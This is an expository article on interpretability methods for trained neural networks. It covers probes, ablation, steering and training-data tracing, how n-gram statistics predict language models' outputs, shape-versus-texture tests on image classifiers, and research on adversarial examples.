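# Explanation methods for trained neural networks and the statistical patterns they reveal

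## Networks, activations and the kinds of question an explanation answers

Explanation methods for neural networks are techniques for finding out what a trained network computes and which regularities in its training data its outputs depend on. They are needed because engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights automatically. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers usually call the field interpretability, and the branch that studies a network's internal workings mechanistic interpretability.

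### What training does to the weights

A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its training consists of a great many small corrections. Suppose the training text contains "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and the network, given the first five words, assigns "are" a probability of 0.2. The loss, which measures the prediction error, is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8 the loss would be about 0.22. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

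$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the average loss over a batch of text and η is the step size. Lowering this loss over a whole corpus amounts to raising the probability the network assigns to that corpus, which is how Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) state the aim of training in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

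The formula doesn't refer to reasons, so any regularity that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, provided the network can express it and the steps happen to lead there. One such regularity is the grammatical rule that the verb agrees with its subject, "keys". A cruder one is that the verb agrees with the most recent noun. This is not a rule of English grammar, and in this sentence it gives "is", because "cabinet" is nearer to the verb. But in the great majority of English sentences the subject is itself the most recent noun, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) points out, so the crude pattern lowers the loss too. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and so fails elsewhere.

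### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the input "The keys to the cabinet", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, here one per word. The network then looks up each token in a learned table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary (about 256,000 entries in Gemma 2B, a small Google model). The row is the token's embedding vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These five vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

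A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To calculate how much position *i* draws from an earlier position *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the results for all positions up to *i* into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. The last position, "cabinet", can then carry the information that a plural noun appeared three words earlier.

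The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron uses its incoming weights to compute a weighted sum of the stream's values, then applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It multiplies its outgoing vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. More generally, an activation is any number or vector that the network computes for a given input, whereas the weights are the same for every input.

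With *h* for the stream and ℓ for the layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the two parts together are:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Since every part only adds to the vector, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything that the heads and neurons added. This lets researchers single out the contribution of one component. A last matrix converts the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 2, "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

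Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced such a route in Gemma 2B, using sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. One attention head in layer 13 adds a vector to the last position, and a single direction in that vector separates plural subjects from singular ones. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this direction. Positive activations of the neuron raise the logits of "are" and "were", and negative activations raise those of "is", "has" and "was". Other heads and neurons also contribute, but a surprising amount of the effect comes from these two.

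An image classifier takes pixel values instead of tokens and outputs one score per label, such as "horse". In the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns.

### Four questions about one verb

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". An explanation could answer four different questions: which pattern in the data leads to that answer, whether the relevant information can be read from the activations, whether the network uses that information, and which training examples produced this behavior. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

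In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, on some of these sentences to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of the test cases. A second network, which received only the common nouns in order, was wrong in 4.2%. Since the nouns alone are enough in around 95% of cases, a high score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a model has learned what a subject is. Sentences are more informative when the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are". On these, the full network's error rate rose to between 5.4% and 6.5%, and the nouns-only network's rose to 46.4%.

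A network can also fail to learn a pattern that is present in its training text. Linzen and his co-authors trained another LSTM only to predict the next word, and it did worse than chance on the harder sentences, although its training text was full of correctly inflected verbs. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* describes later LSTMs that reached high accuracy on agreement in four languages from next-word prediction alone. But according to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models still appear to struggle with agreement in some complex structures, possibly because they rely on specific patterns and surface heuristics where they need a general rule.

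A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used probes to study BERT, a twelve-layer transformer that fills in a masked word from the context on both sides. Given an activation vector *r* of 768 numbers, the probe estimated the probability that a word is singular as σ(θ·r + b), where θ and b are learned and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. At the noun, the probe could recover grammatical number almost perfectly in every layer. At the masked verb, it could recover none of this information before the first layer, but nearly all of it by the middle layers.

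To test whether BERT uses the number information that the probe found, Lasri and colleagues then erased it. They removed each vector's component along θ, trained a new probe on the remainder, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the number. Erasing number at the noun in any of the first eight layers made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often. Erasing it at the noun in later layers did no harm, even though a probe could read it there just as well, because the information had already passed to other positions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result in controlled synthetic tests, where probes recovered with high accuracy a property that the task did not require.

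The erasure is an example of ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of an input or network to see how the output changes. A researcher can delete a word, set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average, or, as with BERT, remove a direction from a vector. Patching is a closely related method in which the researcher replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different input.

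Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what the model does: *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the chosen direction and α the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction that separated plural from singular subjects in English to the output of the layer-13 head while Gemma 2B processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The predicted verb became plural. Subtracting the direction turned plural predictions into singular ones, and the top predicted tokens other than verbs mostly stayed the same. This is good evidence that the direction influences the verb, but weaker evidence that the model ordinarily determines the verb's number only in this way. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may affect several learned features at once or work through unintended pathways.

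Some explanation methods trace a model's behavior to the training examples that taught it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn grammatical patterns from sentences that directly show them. They trained small transformers on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and estimated how strongly each sentence supported the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical wording. For each of fifteen grammatical phenomena, they examined the 60,000 most influential sentences. The median share of direct examples across the phenomena was 5.7%. The highest was 34.1%, for agreement across a distracting noun inside the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

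Estimates of influence can be wrong, so Dai and colleagues retrained the models from scratch without the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples. Removing them lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of matching length and word frequency. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples. Someone who knows exactly where a network represents a noun's number could therefore still be wrong about which training text that representation came from.

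### Faithfulness and plausibility

If someone asks a chatbot why it just wrote "are", it will probably answer that "keys" is plural. We can judge this answer by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it matches what the network computed. These uses of the terms come from work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The chatbot's answer is plausible to anyone who remembers school grammar, but its plausibility isn't evidence that it is faithful. For some models and some sentences, the true explanation may be a less convincing one, such as "It copied the number of the nearest noun."

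Faithfulness is hard to measure because checking an explanation directly would require a description of the network's computation, which researchers don't have. They use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical proxy, which is whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, an observer who is told that the model makes the verb agree with the subject would expect "is" after "The key to the cabinets". If the model writes "are", the explanation has failed, however sensible it sounded. Passing the test is less conclusive, since an explanation may predict the outputs well and still misdescribe how the network produced them.

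### The families of method

Surveys classify the methods in different ways. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts them by whether they locate a component or change its effect. The table below sorts them by what the researcher examines and what the method produces.

| Family | Object | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate statistics | A model's predictions beside those of simple counts from the training text | The share of predictions that the counts reproduce |
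| Altered inputs | A model's behaviour on inputs with one pattern changed, or two in conflict | How often the output follows each pattern |
| Attribution | One input and one output | A score for each part of the input |
| Training-data tracing | One output or behaviour and the training set | Matching passages, or a ranking of examples by estimated influence |
| Probes | Activations with labels for a chosen property | The accuracy with which a small model predicts the property |
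| Sparse dictionaries | Activations without labels | A long list of directions, and the strength of each on a given input |
| Neuron study | One neuron's activation over many inputs | The inputs that activate it most, often with a description |
| Circuits | Components and the connections between them | A subset said to carry out one behaviour |
| Explanations in words | A model's answer or its activations | A written account, from the same model or another |

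Ablation and steering have no row of their own because researchers combine them with most of the other methods. They use a probe or a sparse dictionary to find a candidate direction, then intervene on it to test whether the output depends on it.

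## How far word counts predict a language model's next word

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of such sequences in a corpus. For example, if "time" follows 990 of the 1,000 appearances of "once upon a", the model gives it a probability of 0.99. A transformer also learns from sequences of tokens, so it might do little more than store these counts in compressed form. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by counting sequences in its training data and comparing the n-gram model's predictions with the transformer's.

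### Rules built from counts

Plain n-gram models run into trouble with new text, because most long sequences in it never occurred in the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, therefore used rules that can ignore parts of the context. A rule keeps each recent token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any token can match. If α is the pattern that a rule makes from the context *C*, the rule gives the next token *t* the probability

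$$R(t \mid C) = \frac{\#\{\alpha\, t\}}{\#\{\alpha\, *\}}$$

The numerator counts how often *t* comes directly after the pattern in the training data, and the denominator counts how often any token does.

The table below uses invented counts for the context "the tired dog" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three possible next words.

| Rule | Pattern | Matches | "slept" | "barked" | "ran" |
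|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | the tired dog | 20 | 12 (0.60) | 2 (0.10) | 6 (0.30) |
| Keep, drop, keep | the dog | 1,000 | 100 (0.10) | 500 (0.50) | 400 (0.40) |
| Keep, wildcard, keep | the (any token) dog | 200 | 50 (0.25) | 70 (0.35) | 80 (0.40) |

Suppose the transformer gives "slept" 0.50, "barked" 0.15 and "ran" 0.35. Nguyen mainly measures the gap between two predictions by their variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The distance is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10 for the rule that keeps all three tokens, 0.40 for the rule that drops "tired", and 0.25 for the wildcard rule. The rule that keeps all three tokens therefore describes this prediction best, and it has the same top word as the transformer, "slept". If "the tired dog" had never occurred in the training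 data, that rule would have no counts to use, but the other two would still return a prediction.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, about 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The test covered about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories outside the training set. For each token, Nguyen compared the model's prediction with those of several hundred rules that read up to seven tokens of context, and picked the rule whose prediction was closest. That rule's top token matched the model's in 78% of cases, or 79% when closeness was measured by the largest difference on any single token. By the second measure, the match rate was 68% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia.

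The TinyStories model predicted the actual next token only 69.6% of the time, so the rules must have matched some of its mistakes too. In one story, "climb" follows the words "Roxy loved to", but both the model and the closest rule, which used the pattern "(any token) loved to" after a full stop, predicted "play".

### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

The 79% figure is easy to misread because the closest rule differs from token to token, and nobody can pick it without first looking at the model's output. Nguyen says explicitly that the result describes the predictions but doesn't explain them. Explaining them would require knowing in advance which rule applies and why.

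For comparison, Nguyen tested a single procedure fixed in advance. It finds the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from the counts of what followed that run. The table gives agreement with the model's top token and uses variational distance to measure closeness.

| Prediction from up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
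| Longest match, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest rule, unbroken runs of recent tokens only | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest rule, tokens may also be dropped | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Closest rule, tokens may also become wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The top two rows use the same counts, so the gap of about nine points between them comes entirely from choosing the rule after the fact. Allowing dropped tokens and wildcards adds about twelve more points. Some of that gain presumably reflects real patterns in how the model treats its context, and some comes from having more rules to choose from.

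Nguyen considers an extreme version of this worry, a set of rules with one for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its token with certainty. Such a set would always contain a match for the model's top choice, but its rules would be far from the model's full distribution. The average distance of Nguyen's closest rules fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, which rules out this trivial case. A randomised control would be a stricter test. One could repeat the search with counts from shuffled text, where there is nothing to find, and measure how much agreement it still returns.

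Nguyen trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data. When the five gave similar predictions for a context, some rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training data. Agreement between the models therefore helps to locate rule-like predictions, though it doesn't identify the rule.

### From word frequency to longer sequences

A different approach avoids the problem of picking a rule for each token by fitting one formula to all of a model's predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, approximated the log-probability that a model assigns to a word *w* in a context *c* as a weighted sum of three quantities:

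$$\log p(w \mid c) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{1}(w) + \beta_2 \log p_{5}(w \mid c) + \beta_3\, \mathrm{sim}(w, c)$$

Here *p*₁ is the word's overall frequency in a corpus, and *p*₅ is its 5-gram score, based on the four words before it. If the five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the method shortens the sequence until it finds a match and multiplies the result by 0.4 for each word dropped. The last term measures how similar the word is to its context, using static word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it.

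Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights separately for 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from transformers, including the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Others came from Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers. The test words came from web sentences that were not in the models' training data, and the fit was almost the same on a second set of words not used to set the weights.

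The weights changed in much the same way in every model. Early in training, the weight on word frequency rose steeply while the 5-gram weight stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and after that both changed more slowly. When Michaelov and colleagues correlated the models' predictions with n-grams of each length separately, the correlations peaked in order of length, with single words first and sequences of five last.

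*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported the start of this sequence. Models first matched word frequencies, then bigram probabilities (predictions from the preceding word alone), and then moved away from both. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's predictions eventually began to move away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context, but kept getting closer to rules with six or seven. The shared order probably has more to do with the task than with the architecture, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest. Raising the probability of common words lowers the loss in almost every sentence, whereas knowing what follows a particular four-word phrase helps only where that phrase occurs.

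The mechanism behind an early pattern can change during training. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) followed one neuron that responds to German text, along with the model's ability to complete common German three-token sequences. Both appeared early in training. At first, ablating the neuron barely affected the completions, but in the fully trained model the completions depended heavily on it.

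### What "98% of the variance" means

The headline result from Michaelov and colleagues is that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. The figure is an R², which compares the formula's errors with those of a guess that is always the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Each *y* is the log-probability a model gave to one test word, *ŷ* is the formula's estimate of it, and *ȳ* is the average *y* over all the test words. An R² of 0.98 means the formula's squared errors add up to 2% of those from always guessing the average. It doesn't mean the formula would name the model's next word 98% of the time. It also doesn't measure how well the formula estimates probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary, since the data include only the probability of the word that came next in the text.

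Each model's R² peaked early in training, at between 0.86 and 0.98, when the influence of word frequency was strongest. A model at that stage predicts little beyond how common each word is, so a formula that includes word frequency is almost guaranteed to fit it. R² then fell sharply, and it fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which by then were beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. After that peak, it did not drop below 0.5 in any model. That is still high for a formula with three components, but it is weak evidence about how the models work. A 5-gram table and a transformer both predict English text, and two decent predictors of the same text will tend to agree even if they work differently.

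Some of what the formula misses could be ordinary, such as sequences longer than five words or a better measure of similarity to the context. Michaelov and colleagues list both as limitations. Other parts probably can't be captured by any table of counts. If a prompt introduces a character with a made-up name, a good model can complete that name two pages later, although the name never occurred in the training data. This is a simple case of in-context learning, which uses patterns that appear only in the prompt. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested for one form of it in Pythia 12B, using artificial sequences generated from bigram statistics. The model's predictions improved as it read further into a sequence only after step 8,000 of training. Nguyen's example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which no literal match with seven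 tokens of context could satisfy. Counts presumably can't capture reasoning over several steps either.

Larger models seem to depend less on counts. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models' predictions with the words people chose to complete 3,085 sentence beginnings. The correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while agreement with the human answers generally rose with size. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top five guesses of a 160-million-parameter Pythia included "new", which is common after "a" but unrelated to bees. The top five from the largest model tested included "colony" and what was probably the start of "wasp".

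Nguyen, however, found that agreement hardly changed with model size. On TinyStories it was 77.9% for a 160-million-parameter model and 78.2% for one with 1.4 billion. The texts and models were different, but the method may matter more, because a search through hundreds of rules can find a good match even for a model that no longer follows any single rule closely.

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the limits of short-range statistics. Its "tree-grams" predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree, using learned weights instead of raw counts. With windows of up to about eight tokens, tree-grams did as well as deep transformers on TinyStories, but they fell behind with longer windows. Das and colleagues warn that better training might narrow the gap.

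### N-gram machinery inside the network

None of this shows that a transformer contains anything resembling an n-gram table. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for one directly. They froze a trained model's weights and learned a mask that keeps some of them and sets the others to zero. The mask *M* minimised

$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{masked model}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

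The first term is small when the masked model reproduces bigram predictions, and the second penalises the share of weights that the mask keeps. In GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, keeping about 10 million weights was enough for the masked model's token-by-token losses to have a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram model's. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough, not counting the token embeddings and output matrix, which the mask left untouched. The first layer's MLP contained the largest share of the selected weights.

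The search is flexible enough that Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially after giving them trained embeddings, though the correlations were lower. Ablation gave better evidence that the selected weights matter. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model left the model repeating a single common token, while removing a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect. But removing the subnetwork ruined all of the model's predictions, so the selected weights may do something more general than store bigrams. Chang and Bergen also found that the subnetwork reproduces a sharp change in the first layer, where the activations shift from representing the current token towards representing the next one.

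In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the OPT models, a family of transformers from Meta, for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron counted as a detector if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it fired at least 95% of the time that one of them appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of its layers. One fires on forms of the word "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", much as an entry in a bigram table would. It also lowers the score of "weather" itself, and over 80% of the detectors likewise lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. Larger models had more detectors, both for single tokens and for two- and three-token sequences. A larger model can therefore contain more n-gram detectors even though its predictions are further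 from n-gram statistics.

### Adding counts to larger models

In 2026 several groups gave transformers n-gram information and measured how much it helped. If models already learned these statistics in training using negligible resources, the addition should help very little. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, counted sequences of up to six tokens in a large training corpus. At each position, their system looks up the tokens that most often followed the preceding ones and adds a weighted average of their vectors to the model's input. This improved the loss of a billion-parameter model as much as 57% more computation would. However, the table of counts took up 797 gigabytes, so some of the benefit may come from rare sequences that a model of this size cannot store.

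In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a related design, called Engram, in a model with 27 billion parameters. Engram uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors, and the residual stream determines how much weight each vector gets. The model outperformed one with the same number of parameters and training computation, and it gained more on some reasoning tests than on tests of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct names and stock phrases from separate tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model whose lookup tables hold 196 billion parameters and cover sequences of two, three and four tokens.

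Enlarging the lookup table helps only up to a point. In smaller models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues held total size and computation fixed and varied the table's share of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. The models did best when that share was 20% to 25%. At around 60%, they did no better than models without a table.

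## Texture, shape and sentence patterns: tests with altered inputs

The same patch of pixels hardly ever occurs in two photographs, so photographs have no equivalent of an n-gram table. To find out which patterns an image classifier uses, researchers often alter the input instead, removing one pattern or combining two that indicate different classes. They have to suspect a pattern before they can test for it, so this method could easily miss a source tag in the corner of horse photographs.

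### A cat with elephant skin

People can recognise a cat from a line drawing, which has a cat's shape but no fur. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks also recognised objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

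The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings just because they differ from its training images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made "cue-conflict" images, which look more like photographs. They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly.

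Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score was the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape, and the texture bias came from the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. If small patches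 are enough to label most of the photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn anything else.

### Problems with the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in this design. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. For example, a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The style-transfer program also spread the texture over the background, so more of the image supported the texture label than the shape label. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

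Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments that bear on these objections. In one, they filled a silhouette with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker, which is consistent with the second objection, although these images are harder to interpret. In the other, they told people to ignore shape and answer by texture. People still showed a substantial shape bias, which the icons probably can't fully explain.

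Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the textures are often hard to recognise. When they asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to the shape-bias score because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On their own benchmark, which uses cleaner images and a different score, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

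Even a flawless conflict test would only measure which cue determines the label when the two point to different labels, not how much the network depends on each cue. Suppose a network adds up points, and an animal's shape gives the matching label 2 points while its texture gives 3. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2. The same happens with every such mixture, so the network's shape bias is 0%. But if an ordinary cat's texture is removed, "cat" still has 2 points and no other label has any, so the network gets it right. The network therefore doesn't depend on texture when both cues point to the same label, as they usually do in real photographs.

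### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network depends on a cue by suppressing that cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

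Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | >99% |
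| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet50 rows have the same architecture, so better training alone raised the share of accuracy kept without local shape from 28% to 62%. EfficientNet kept only 24%, so better training doesn't always help this much.

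Comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons along a row, because all the results in a column come from the same alteration, while the alterations in a row differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They also acknowledge that no transformation isolates a cue completely, and shuffling adds artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network.

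Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for unequal strength. They described each image with a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

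One test suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with a distortion that bends the image smoothly, then compared their effects when both damaged the image equally. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

Much of this reversal probably comes from replacing the shuffle with a gentler distortion, and the matching may not be the main reason for it. Before any matching, at the one fixed setting that Jiang and colleagues report for each transformation, four of the five networks already lost more from the blur. Gaussian blur also removes about a third of the shape, by Burgert and colleagues' measurements. Whether these networks depend more on shape or on texture still seems to vary with how the researcher removes each one.

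The evidence better supports the distinction between preferring shape and depending on it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted images. Such training makes a network prefer shape when shape and texture conflict, but shuffling the pieces of an image reduced this network's accuracy about as much as an ordinary network's.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

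Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 networks on datasets from three fields. These datasets have different numbers of categories, so they rescaled accuracy to make the results comparable:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With ten categories, for example, chance is 10%. A network that falls from 90% to 50% has a relative accuracy of 0.5.

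On everyday photographs, networks lost the most accuracy when shape was removed. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy, presumably because colour helps identify skin conditions and stained cells. Networks depended on texture most strongly for satellite and aerial images, where colour also mattered. Many categories in these images, such as fields and residential areas, have a characteristic surface pattern but no fixed outline.

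Categories within one dataset can differ in the same way. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, losing local shape harmed recognition more than losing texture. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole. Texture is a sensible way to recognise any of these, so relying on texture isn't always a shortcut.

### Patterns that people cannot see

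Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use patterns people can't see, as well as visible ones such as texture and shape. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes exploit patterns that predict the label in ordinary images, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flaws in the network.

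To test this, they took each training image *x*, picked a target label *t*, and searched for a nearby image that a standard classifier would label *t*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

Here *L* is the classifier's loss for the label *t*, and ε limits the size of the change. Ilyas and colleagues then gave the altered image the label *t*. In the resulting training set, a picture that looks like a dog might have the label "cat", and most of the labels would look wrong to a person. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

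| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten categories) | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks learned a lot from images that looked mislabelled. In the random version, the tiny changes might have slightly strengthened visible cues for the new label. The last row is a stricter test because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats, which lowers its accuracy. The network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from something other than the visible content.

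Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, an explanation of its decision in terms of ears and fur may be plausible but can't be fully faithful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by using similar datasets with several training methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks that learned from labels reached 65% of the accuracy that the original images gave. With a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figure was only 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one training method. This suggests that the patterns carry little general information about the objects, which is consistent with the original result because that result was about classifiers that learn from labels.

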